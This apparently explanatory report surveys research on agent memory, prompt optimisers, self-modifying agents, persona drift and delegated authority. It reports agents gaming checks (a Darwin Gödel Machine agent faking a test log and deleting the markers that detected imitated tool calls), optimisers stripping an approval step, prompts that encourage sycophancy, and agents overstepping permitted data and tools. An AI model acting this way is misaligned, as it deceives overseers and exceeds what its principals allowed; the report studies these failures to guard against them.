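In the second step of the loop, the agent often judges its own work. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. Models from all six families tested showed self-bias, a tendency to overrate their own output. Their revisions became more fluent but did not necessarily improve in the intended way, for example by translating more accurately. Larger models were more resistant to the bias, and outside feedback reduced it. The models are now old, but self-bias matters for memory because an agent that overrates a poor result may save the method behind it as a lesson.

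*Honest Lying* (2026) found that agents using the Reflexion method sometimes stored false explanations for their failures. The risk arises when an agent learns only that it failed, writes its own explanation, and reads that explanation before later attempts. If a login test failed because a server was down, an agent might record that the password check was too strict and then keep loosening it. The researchers tested only Reflexion, and their test of whether false memories caused later failures covered only two environments.

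Zhang, Hu and colleagues found evidence that self-judgement is harmful in some tasks but not others. Their agent learned during two kinds of financial task, with or without access to the correct answers.

| Task | No lessons | Lessons with correct answers | Lessons without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling items in financial documents | 70.7% | 76.7% | 67.3% |
| Financial calculations | 67.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |

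Learning without the correct answers made the agent worse at labelling but better at calculation. It also improved the agent's performance on the simulated apps, where the agent could at least see whether its code ran.

Outside feedback does not solve the problem if it measures the wrong thing. The service agent learned to give refunds from users' ratings, and tests can objectively confirm only what they check. Zhang, Lin and colleagues' agents had the correct solutions and still wrote lessons that made them perform worse. Having agents judge their own work adds a source of error, but a lesson can be too broad even when the judgement behind it is correct.

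### The case for written lessons

Written lessons can be very useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system in which one model proposes short, separate lessons and an ordinary program merges them into the store, so no model rewrites the whole text. Average scores on the simulated apps rose from 42.4% to 59.5%. Without memory, an agent would also have to ask users for their preferences in every session and would repeat mistakes that someone had already corrected.

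People can read these lessons and remove a bad one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues raised a shopping agent's success rate by deleting one workflow from its memory that had made it keep clicking "Next" instead of buying anything. Changes to a model's weights are much harder to undo. When Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had become less safe by training itself, its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

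But a person can correct a note only if they can tell it is wrong. The note "When a test disagrees with frozen code, update the test" may look sensible to someone who has forgotten the date library. Telling an agent to be cautious about all its memories helps only partly. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

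A more specific remedy is to record each lesson with the conditions under which it applies. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), broad lessons harmed other tasks more than specific lessons did, and narrowing their scope repaired many of the harmful ones. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that require an agent to cite particular past events for each lesson. Liang and colleagues suggest recording the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission. In the test-repair example, the note could read: "The developer approved updating the date test because the library's makers had changed the format on purpose." An agent with a failing login test would then have a reason to check whether accepting expired sessions was intentional.

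## Does an agent that edits its own persona or system prompt keep its purpose?

Some agents can rewrite their own instructions as well as add stored lessons to them. The system prompt, including any persona file the harness puts in it, applies to every session, so one bad edit can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Edits to the system prompt happen in three ways, which differ in who writes them and what determines whether they last.

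| Practice | Who writes the edit | What selects it | Does a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent maintains a file about its own character | The agent | The agent's judgement, or a request from the user | Often not beforehand, though the agent may have to tell the user |
| An optimiser rewrites a system prompt | A model that reads records of test runs | A score on test tasks | Not during the search, but a person can read the final prompt before using it |
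| An agent changes its own code and prompts | The agent | A benchmark score, which influences which versions the system develops further | Not edit by edit, though people can review the record |

### How a prompt optimiser works

A prompt optimiser searches for a prompt that earns a high score, and leaves the model's weights alone. The method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA* works like this:

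1. Put the original prompt in a pool and score it on a set of validation tasks.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool at random, favouring prompts that do best on many individual tasks.
3. Run the system with that prompt on a few training tasks, and record its steps, its score and any feedback, such as error messages.
4. Give a model the prompt and these records, and have it write a revised prompt.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same few tasks. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on the validation tasks.
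6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget for test runs is spent, then return the prompt with the best average validation score.

The edits can be large. In one search task, optimisation turned a one-line prompt asking for a query into about a page of advice on what earlier searches tend to miss. Across six tasks, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer runs, which helps explain why developers want such tools.

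These steps don't require a revised prompt to keep the limits in the original. The model in step 4 may keep them, but step 5 checks only the score.

### A limit that costs points

Suppose a coding agent's prompt includes the developer's rule "Show me the change before you merge it". An optimiser tests the prompt on 100 bugs and awards a point for each working fix that the agent merges before a deadline. A simulated developer approves the changes, but sometimes after the deadline.

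| Prompt | Working fixes | Fixes that miss the deadline awaiting approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 12 | 68 |
| Better debugging advice, approval step kept | 86 | 12 | 74 |
| Better debugging advice, approval step removed | 86 | 0 | 86 |

The optimiser returns the third prompt. The developer sees the score rise from 68 to 86 but may not realise that two thirds of the gain came from removing the approval step. This can happen even if no model in the loop has the goal of reducing oversight.

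Adding the limit to the score helps only if the penalty is large enough. If each unapproved merge subtracts *λ* points, the third prompt scores 86 − 86*λ*, which is below the second prompt's 74 only when *λ* is greater than about 0.14. With a penalty of 0.1 points per merge, the optimiser would still remove the approval step.

If a limit doesn't lower the score, optimising for the score creates no pressure to remove it. But if a rewrite happens to drop the limit, there is no pressure to restore it either.

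### Do optimisers remove unscored requirements?

Han and Kim (2026) tested this directly in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* They fixed their hypotheses and analyses before the main runs, then used GEPA and two other optimisers, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. The clearest results came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The original prompt contained four requirements:

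- Respond with one JSON object and nothing else.
- Cite only paragraphs that appear in the supplied text.
- Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text does not contain the answer.
- Keep the answer to 20 words.

The optimisers received credit only for correct answers. The first results resembled the invented example. Accuracy at least doubled, while citation violations rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, depending on the optimiser. But the optimised prompts led the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to reason at length before answering, and Han and Kim had limited responses to 200 tokens. Many responses hit the limit before reaching the answer, and the scoring rule counted each one as violating every applicable requirement. Han and Kim then tested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

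| HotpotQA result | Original prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 200-token limit | 19% | 54% | 41% | 52% |
| Correct answers, 1,024-token limit | 19% | 62% | 64% | 55% |
| No readable answer, 200-token limit | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable answer, 1,024-token limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unanswerable questions marked as such, 200-token limit | 89% | 33% | 22% | 58% |
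| Unanswerable questions marked as such, 1,024-token limit | 89% | 88% | 90% | 88% |

With the higher limit, almost all of the apparent damage disappeared. Violations of the rules on citations, unanswerable questions and length were at most half a point more common than under the original prompt. The key phrases of the requirements also remained in 61 of 63 cases.

The requirement to respond "UNANSWERABLE" to unanswerable questions survived the search. Every question the optimisers used had an answer, so that response could never earn a point. A limit can evidently last without support from the score, perhaps because the model that writes the revisions tends to keep explicit requirements.

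The rule about JSON fared worse. The model had usually broken it under the original prompt too, but mostly by wrapping the object in formatting marks that a program can easily strip. Under the optimised prompts, 26% to 62% of responses put reasoning before the object, up from 3% under the original. The rule was still in the prompt, but other text encouraged the model to break it, so checking only whether the rule had been kept would have missed the problem. The rule may also have lowered scores, since reasoning first often helps with multi-step questions, but Han and Kim did not test that separately.

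These findings do not support a general claim that optimisation removes unscored limits, but they do not rule out the mechanism in the invented example either. The study used one model to answer the questions, each run explored at most ten prompts, and the main analysis could have missed effects smaller than about 15 points. None of the requirements limited what an agent could do to files, money or other people.

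Han and Kim also tried to make the optimisers follow the requirements. When any violation reduced a response's score to zero, GEPA's share of strictly valid JSON rose from 19% to 74%, but its accuracy fell from 54% to 47%. MIPROv2 returned the original prompt in all six question-answering runs. Rejecting any prompt that increased violations discarded every optimised HotpotQA prompt, along with the accuracy gains. Both tests used the 200-token limit, so they partly penalised responses for being cut off.

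### Can a person spot the problem by reading the prompt?

People can at least read an optimised prompt, unlike a change to a model's weights. Biddulph and colleagues made use of this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), where they gave the prompt optimiser GEPA three deliberately flawed scores. One rewarded a model for agreeing with false ideas when the user's history suggested trust in AI advice. The resulting prompt set out the whole strategy, which was to check the user's history, correct users who were sceptical of AI advice, and confirm the suspicions of those who trusted it.

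Most of the optimised prompts that caused frequent gaming of the score described the gaming in plain English. Removing the lines that described it generally reduced the gaming and improved performance on the real task. Models that learned similar behaviour through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

Reading the prompt won't catch every problem. In a few cases, Biddulph and colleagues removed the main description of the gaming and found that the remaining lines still encouraged it indirectly. A prompt may also omit a bad behaviour that the model had before the optimiser started. A reader who checked Han and Kim's prompts for the JSON rule would usually have found it.

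Longer prompts are harder to check for missing limits. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) reports that prompts written by the optimiser TextGrad grew to as much as 14.7 times their original length. In one example, TextGrad wrote a prompt of 4,002 characters, while the paper's own optimiser wrote one of 350 that passed the same test just as reliably. A developer could check the shorter prompt for a missing limit in a few seconds.

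Singhal and colleagues also looked for "prompt hacking", in which a prompt exploits the evaluation criteria instead of satisfying them. A judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from their own optimiser. These rates rest on one model's judgments, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which coding agents edit their own programs, including their tools and ways of working. In each round, the system picks an earlier version of the agent, usually one with a high score and few descendants. That version studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The system then tests the new version on coding tasks and archives it if it still runs and can edit code. Low-scoring versions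 stay in the archive because a later version may build something useful on them.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software repair tasks, up from 20%, using the same underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is now old, but two failures from this work are still instructive.

Sakana AI, which took part in the research, describes the first case in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. An agent wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later proceeded as if its code had passed.

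The researchers then asked the system to fix this habit, which led to the second failure. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model's own text contained those markers, it had imitated a tool call instead of making one. One version scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements. Another scored 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check could no longer detect imitations.

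This is a real case of the problem in the invented approval example. The score did not cover the instruction to leave the markers alone, and the agent earned points by breaking it. It is less clear that the agent meant to cheat, because it could not see the checking code, and its own comment described the edit as a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers". It might have been tidying the logs, though the edit earned points either way. Zhang and colleagues add that agents gamed the check more often when they could see the checking code, which suggests that at least some of the gaming was a response to how the check worked.

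This case comes from a single run of 150 rounds, with each version tested on just three tasks, so it does not show how often self-modifying agents break such limits. The researchers caught it because the archive recorded every change. They had also prevented the agents from controlling which versions were developed further.

Some later systems have less separation of this kind. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. Making changes during a task leaves a person less opportunity to review them before the agent uses them.

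Zhang and colleagues point out that the same process could make agents safer if the score included safety. They acknowledge that it would be hard to give a system a reason to keep its safety rules as it changes. They suggest exploring designs in which the agent cannot modify one part of itself, and that part can halt the rest.

### Personas that change during a conversation

An agent's persona can also shift while the text that describes it stays the same. Comparing old and new versions of the persona file would not reveal this drift.

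*The Assistant Axis* (2026), from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, links a model's usual assistant persona to a direction in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A model's position along that direction is "somewhat fragile". Both deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can push the model away from its usual persona.

Long coding sessions can have a similar effect. *ContextEcho* tested 23 models from ten organisations and found persona drift across model families. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Summarising the session through compaction did not reliably restore the original persona. However, the models were continuing sessions recorded from other agents, and the study did not test how far all 23 would drift over their own work.

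*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reconstructs a case in which "Paul", an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 in a modified version of OpenClaw, lost its persona but remembered having had it. In follow-up experiments, the researchers waited until the agent's behaviour seemed to have recovered, then asked, "who am I talking to right now?" to check for confusion about identity that ordinary replies might not reveal.

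None of this shows that an agent has lost its principal's goal. In ContextEcho, the changes were mainly in how models described themselves and in their tone. A coding agent could forget its assigned name and still fix the login bug without leaving the auth folder. It could also keep its name and manner while ignoring the folder limit, so a stable persona is weak evidence that an agent has kept its purpose.

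### Persona files that agents rewrite

An agent that edits its own persona file usually isn't optimising for a score, but a request to change its style can still remove a limit on its behaviour. OpenClaw's personality guide has a ready-made prompt for rewriting SOUL.md, the agent's persona file. Most of the prompt is about humour, brevity and strong opinions, but it also includes an instruction to delete "every rule that sounds corporate", meaning anything that could appear in an employee handbook.

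The starting version of that file includes the approval step quoted earlier and a rule against leaking private information into shared spaces. Both could easily appear in an employee handbook. An agent that deleted them would be following the user's words, but a user who wanted a livelier assistant would hardly expect it to become less careful with private information. The guide recommends keeping operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md, which this rewrite would not touch, but this protects only the rules that someone has put there.

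*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few experiments in which agents could revise their own personas. The experiment placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert with limited water. Each agent had a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and the profiles ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. The original profile stayed fixed, but an agent could edit a second copy once it had accumulated enough important memories. The agent saw both versions when deciding whether to edit.

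Across three short runs of 40 steps each, only 8 of 75 agents changed their profiles. Five of these were in the run that prompted agents to reflect most readily, and one was in the run that prompted them least readily. In a separate set of longer runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

Some ruthless agents added boundaries that protected others. This departed from the persona the researchers had assigned, even though most people would welcome the change. It may reflect a pull towards the model's usual values, but Ng and colleagues have not yet run the comparison without personas that could test this. Simple counts can also mislead. In one run, the ruthless agents gained nine boundaries overall, but the net gain in boundaries protecting others was only one.

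The experiment measured what agents wrote about themselves, not whether their behaviour changed to match. The agents saw their old and new profiles side by side, which may have encouraged them to write about personal change. It also meant they could still see the original, unlike an agent that overwrites its only persona file. Apparently no one has yet published a test of whether an agent that rewrites its persona over many sessions continues to respect its user's limits.

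Restoring an agent's original persona file may not undo the effects of an edit. In a small experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed the self-description of an agent running on gpt-4.1-mini from careful to decisive, then let it build up memories. Restoring the original description while keeping the memories did not return the agent's behaviour to what it had been. The experiment was preliminary and the model is old, but the result makes sense if notes written under one persona still act as instructions under another. Someone who restores SOUL.md should therefore also check what the agent stored while the edited version was in use.

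Some systems give people more control over the file. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, part of the Hermes Agent documentation, directs the user to edit SOUL.md, while the agent saves its own memories. In *L3M* (2026), each agent works from its own copy of a shared persona and can edit that copy freely, but changes reach the shared version only when a person gives the command. The designers' reason is that a persona is the "highest-privilege text an agent reads". An agent can still drift by editing its own copy, but a person can compare that copy with the shared version, which is also where new agents start.

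## How much authority should a model-written instruction carry?

A system prompt normally carries the authority of the company or developer that wrote it, and the first message normally carries the user's. A subagent's first message comes instead from the orchestrator, another model, which may also write the system prompt. If the brief for the login bug ends with "The user has approved the merge", the subagent has to decide whether to act on that sentence.

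### Ranking instructions by position

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed that a model should rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above text that arrives through tools, such as web pages. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of such conflicts, which made it better at resisting prompt injection, including types of attack not in the training examples. AI companies still use the idea, though that model is long obsolete.

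The instruction hierarchy protects a developer's instructions from outsiders. It is less useful when models write some of the text in both the developer's and the outsider's positions, because an agent cannot tell from an instruction's position in the conversation who wrote it or whether it still matches the principal's wishes.

Models also follow the hierarchy unevenly. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave models incompatible formatting instructions in the system prompt and the user message, and found that they often failed to prioritize the system prompt. Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced them more than the system and user labels did. These models are now old too, but the finding suggests that a sentence such as "The user has approved the merge" might persuade a subagent because it mentions the user, even though the user did not write it.

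Newer models also differed in Menon and colleagues' direct conflict test, but whether a model followed the system prompt did not reliably predict whether it would resist inherited drift.

### The companies' rules for their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Its core is a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as "a framework for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation". Instructions come from OpenAI, developers and users, and each has an authority level. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), tool outputs and quoted text had no authority by default, so a model was supposed to treat any instructions in them as information.

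OpenAI released the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the chain of command is "fundamentally unchanged" and that the Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level, called root. An orchestrator therefore cannot create a root-level rule, whatever it writes in a brief. Under the chain of command, a brief that arrives as a developer or user message would have developer or user authority, respectively.

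A model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or taking it indirectly. If the developer told an orchestrator to show them a change before merging it, the orchestrator should not have a subagent merge it unseen. This rule helps only while the restriction is still in the orchestrator's context. An orchestrator that lost the approval step during compaction could delegate the merge without any sign that it was evading a limit.

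In a passage of the new edition that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also wants a model to help users reflect, but not to treat its prediction of their eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". An orchestrator that expects the developer to like the login fix should therefore not report that the developer has approved it.

OpenAI also moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This change could matter more for subagents than for ordinary chats. If a subagent gives its orchestrator a user's authority, the orchestrator's brief could waive the principle without the human user knowing. This is an inference from the authority levels, and no one has reported such a failure.

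Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) explicitly covers orchestrators. Its "principals" are Anthropic, operators who build products with Claude, and users. A party's role depends on its place in the conversation, not on whether it is a person, so a Claude orchestrator is "acting as an operator and/or user for each of the ...". In this report's terms, the orchestrator is in a principal's position, but the developer is still the principal whose wishes count.

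The orchestrator should treat text it receives from its subagents differently, as "conversational inputs", a category that also includes search results and documents. Any instructions in that text are information for the orchestrator to consider. For example, "The user has approved the merge" comes from the subagent's operator or user when it appears in a brief, but is only a claim for the orchestrator to evaluate when it appears in a subagent's report, even if the same model wrote both.

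Anthropic limits how much Claude should trust a principal because of its position. Operators can expand a user's permissions, but not beyond the operator's own. If a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from the operator, Claude should normally trust it only as much as it would trust the user, unless something verifies its origin. Claude can be less wary when the text asks for more caution. By analogy, a subagent could accept "do not merge" without proof but ask for evidence before accepting "the user has approved the merge". Anthropic expected to add more detailed guidance on systems with several agents.

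Both companies are describing how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). A developer can't assume that a subagent will follow these rules just because a company has published them.

### Inherit the authority or check the claim?

One position is that an orchestrator's instruction should carry the principal's authority within the scope the principal delegated. Delegation depends on something like this, since a subagent that refused to run the login tests until the developer confirmed the request would be useless. The orchestrator has also usually seen more of the conversation than the subagent, including any later changes to the task. Employees likewise follow a manager's reasonable instructions without asking the company's owner to confirm each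 one.

Inheritance has a limit, which one can write as a relation between sets of permitted actions:

*subagent's permissions* ⊆ *orchestrator's permissions* ⊆ *what the principal allowed*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. An orchestrator can pass on all or part of its authority, but can't add to it. But a subagent with only a brief, such as the one that permitted edits to "any related files", can't check whether the orchestrator had the authority it passed on.

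The opposing position is that the subagent should treat the brief as information and check it against the principal's own words. The experiments on handoffs support this, because orchestrators wrote clear, plausible briefs that added wrong details to tasks and weakened binding limits. These mistakes are also hard for people to catch. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* acknowledges that subagents make it harder for users to understand and steer work that is "no longer neatly visible as a single thread of actions".

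To check an instruction against the principal's messages, a subagent needs access to them, which ordinary subagents don't have. It may also misread the messages, and if it is a copy of the orchestrator, it may misread them in the same way the orchestrator did. An agent that insists on the principal's original words could also resist a legitimate correction that reaches it through the orchestrator.

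The invented login bug example shows where the positions lead to different actions. In each row, the brief includes the sentence "The user has approved the merge."

| What actually happened | Subagent that accepts the sentence | Subagent that checks the developer's messages |
|---|---|---|
| The developer read the change and wrote "Merge it" | Merges correctly | Finds the approval and merges |
| The developer wrote "Looks good so far" about the plan | Merges without approval | Finds no approval and asks |
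| The developer approved the change, but an agent then edited it again | Merges a version the developer has not seen | Stops only if it also checks which version the developer approved |
| The developer wrote "Merge it yourself if the tests pass", and they passed | Merges correctly | Finds the permission and merges |

A subagent that tries to check but can't access the messages would have to stop in all four cases, including the two where it could have merged. Access alone is not enough either, because in the third case the subagent would find a genuine approval message, but for an older version.

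However, the first position does not really justify accepting the sentence. The developer kept the decision about merging, so the orchestrator has no authority over it to pass on and can only report what the developer decided. Unlike "Run the login tests", which is an instruction within the orchestrator's scope, "The user has approved the merge" is a statement about a past event and may be false.

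A sensible rule is to let ordinary instructions inherit authority and to check claims that a person has lifted a limit. The subagent can often recognise such a claim from its wording, even if the brief omits the original limit. But an orchestrator that just writes "Merge the fix" makes no such claim, so the rule would work only if the subagent also treated merging as an action that needs evidence of approval.

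How much checking is worthwhile depends on the possible harm. Suppose a claimed approval is false with probability *q*, acting on a false one costs *H*, and a check that always finds the truth costs *c*. Checking pays when:

*qH* > *c*

If one claim in 50 is false and undoing a bad merge takes five hours, the expected loss from not checking is six minutes. Asking the developer is worthwhile if it takes one minute. If undoing the merge takes five minutes, the expected loss is six seconds, and asking would waste time. These numbers are illustrative, and some harms, such as leaked passwords, can't be undone.

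In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they think clear rules make most sense when errors would be severe enough that predictability matters. A system can firmly require evidence before an agent makes a payment or merges code, while still letting the agent judge how to investigate a bug.

Sun and colleagues' experiment on damaged handoffs also supports checking. A mild prompt to look for authorisation prevented almost all the forbidden actions, so an agent may not need the whole conversation to notice that approval is missing. But if subagents apply more caution only to permissions and readily accept every added restriction, they would accept an invented one, such as the earlier requirement to keep the old session format, without checking it.

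### How often agents exceed their authority

The case for letting model-written instructions inherit the principal's authority is weaker if orchestrators often misjudge what the principal has allowed. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to do more than people had meant.

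Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency systematically in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. They define authorisation drift as an agent going beyond its permitted actions while pursuing the user's goal, without an attacker or any outside instruction to do so. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record the agent needs. The agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

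The benchmark has 648 simulated tasks in seven areas, including finance, security and office work. Each task offers an acceptable way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. The temptation comes from ordinary-looking details in tool results, which make a further step seem useful but do not tell the agent to take it. Agents can go too far in four ways:

- **Data:** they read information beyond what the task permits.
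- **Tools:** they use tools beyond the permitted ones.
- **Scope:** they do work beyond the request.
- **Time:** they continue or make new plans after they should have stopped.

Some limits on an agent's authority are explicit, while others rest on professional norms. For example, an agent exceeds its authority if it takes a high-risk action that a reasonable professional would confirm first, even if nobody has prohibited it. Merging code that the owner expects to review could be one such action.

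A program compared each tool call with a prepared list of violations. Separately, a model that did not see the unauthorised steps judged whether the agent had completed the task, so useful material from a forbidden search could not directly improve that judgement. Cao and colleagues evaluated 25,207 runs across 13 models and three kinds of harness. The table shows results for some of the models in the simplest harness.

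| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its authority | Completed the task within its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. Ministral, a mid-sized model, completed fewer tasks than Claude but stayed within its authority on more of them. Llama-4-Maverick rarely exceeded its authority, but mainly because it accomplished little. A developer who chose an orchestrator by completion rate alone could therefore choose one that often exceeds its authority.

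Model size does not explain the pattern. Among the smaller Qwen models, the rate rose from 45% for the 4-billion-parameter version to 61% for the 35-billion one, but the 397-billion model had a lower rate than both. Failures also tended to recur when the same orchestrator repeated a task. On tasks where one of the three models with the highest rates exceeded its authority at least once in four attempts, it did so in about 83% to 86% of attempts on average.

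Reading too much data was the most common failure and usually happened fairly early in a run. Extra work and a failure to stop tended to come later. An orchestrator's early searches could matter most, because it might put what it found into briefs for several subagents. Under a simple rule of inheritance, the subagents would have no reason to question where that material came from.

These rates do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues built every task around a temptation and kept only tasks where the agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. Half of those runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which later had the highest rate of all 13 models. The selection may have favoured temptations that work especially well on that model.

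Some tasks may also have had no good alternative to the shortcut. A person checked 20 of them and found that only 70% had a feasible path within the agent's authority. But in 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run across eight models succeeded without a violation, so most of the overreach was avoidable.

Separating planning from execution did not produce a reliable agent. When one component planned and another carried out the steps, the share of runs in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exceeded its authority fell from 61% to 8%, but its success rate in the runs without violations also fell, from 94% to 23%. For Llama-3.1-8B, violations rose from 12% to 21%. The benchmark did not test delegated subagents, so it offers evidence about the judgement of a possible orchestrator, but not about how authority changes when one model briefs another.

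### What a signature can prove

A principal who gives an agent limited credentials does not have to rely entirely on its judgement. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues (2025) propose extending the standards that websites already use for logins and permissions. A person would issue an agent a digital credential that identifies both of them and states what the agent may do. A service could check the credential before carrying out the agent's request.

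Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) discusses chains of agents in which each agent passes authority and responsibility to the next. One way to protect such a chain is to let each agent narrow a credential before passing it on, but never widen it. This enforces the relation between permissions described above, even when a brief misstates it.

Li and colleagues apply such limits to a login fault much like the running example. The agent that writes the fix can edit only the folder with the login code. Another agent can run tests, and a third can delete only temporary files. If a brief omits the developer's folder limit and tells the first agent to edit "any related files", the permissions still prevent that agent from changing the payment code.

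Permissions do less to ensure that the fix is good. An agent could stay inside the auth folder and still make the login code accept expired sessions. Every edit would be permitted, but the login check would no longer serve its purpose. Li and colleagues make the general point that "a locally valid action can still be semantically unsafe". They propose signed records of the constraints themselves, which the next section examines.

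A signature also doesn't prove that an instruction matches what the developer wanted. Suppose the developer signs a credential that lets the orchestrator direct work on the login bug. The orchestrator then writes "Make the login tests pass" and signs the brief. The subagent can verify that the brief came from the orchestrator, that the developer delegated the work, and that nobody altered the text afterwards. But these checks can't show that the orchestrator has replaced the developer's goal, a working login, with passing tests.

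The same applies to an orchestrator's signed statement that the user has approved the merge. The signature identifies who made the statement but does not make it true. For stronger evidence, the developer could sign an approval tied to the exact version of the code, and the service that stores the code could refuse any merge without a matching approval. If an agent edited the fix again, the approval would no longer work, which also handles the third case in the table, where a genuine approval no longer covered the current code.

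With that arrangement, it matters much less whether the subagent believes the orchestrator's claim, because a false claim isn't enough for the merge to go through. But the developer has to set up the control in advance, and it works only for actions that a program can block. Permission settings can't be used to check whether an instruction to "improve the login flow" still means fixing the bug.

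## How can one check that the principal's intent has survived?

No single check can establish whether the principal's intent has survived, because an agent can receive the principal's exact words and ignore them, or happen to stay within a limit that was lost from its instructions. The table lists the main checks, from those that protect an instruction's wording to those that assess what the agent did.

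| Check | What a good result establishes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Store the principal's exact words outside the summary | The agent still has the words | Tested: violations fell sharply |
| Have a program test each action against a rule | The rule can still stop an action | Partly tested, on recorded runs and invented tasks |
| Compare each clause with the original at every handoff | No handoff dropped or weakened a clause | Common in experiments, but a proposal as a routine safeguard |
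| Compare a summary with the agent's next steps | The summary supports the work in progress | Tested for task success, not for limits |
| Have the agent read its instructions back to the principal | The principal agrees with the agent's understanding | Proposal |
| Tempt a copy of the agent to break a clause | The clause still affects behaviour | Tested as a measurement |
| Swap the model that writes or reads a handoff | Which of the two causes a failure | Tested as a measurement |
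| Judge each action against the principal's own request | The action is within what the principal allowed | Tested on simulated office tasks |

### Keeping the words

The surest way to preserve the wording of a limit is to keep models from rewriting it. Chen tested this with a method called Constraint Pinning, in which the harness copies the rules into a store that compaction does not touch, restores them word for word after every summary, and checks that the new context still contains them. Pinning eliminated the violations that compaction had caused in all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

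Pinning a rule so that it keeps reappearing did not seem to make agents too cautious when Chen asked three models to carry out permitted versions of the forbidden actions, such as emailing a colleague when the rule banned emails to outsiders. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of these actions, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule only in the full conversation. A general warning to treat outside text as untrusted did not work in place of pinning. Agents broke the rules in 43% of episodes with the warning and 40% with no protection, because a warning can't restore a rule that a summary has deleted.

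Pinning can still fail if a message falsely claims the authority to cancel a rule. Labelling the rule as the operator's own made this less common but did not prevent it. Chen concludes that a full solution needs a channel outside the text the model reads, through which only the real operator can change the rules. Pinning also works only for rules that someone can quote.

Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to decide which sentences to pin. It read each user message separately and copied any constraint that would continue to apply onto a list, which the harness added to the summary. The list kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of constraints, depending on the kind of session, whereas summaries alone lost most of them. Compliance rose from about 54%, barely better than guessing between two answers, to between 93.4% and 96.3%. This was within about two points of the rate when the researchers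 restated the constraint just before the question. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

Even if each of the developer's two limits has a 94% chance of reaching the list, both reach it only 88% of the time. The model also reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a limit in a project file. A working system would have to remove constraints that the user revokes, or the list would keep restoring cancelled instructions. Agents may also break a limit that does reach them. In the inbox experiment, they deleted emails even after the user had restated the limit.

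### Keeping the force

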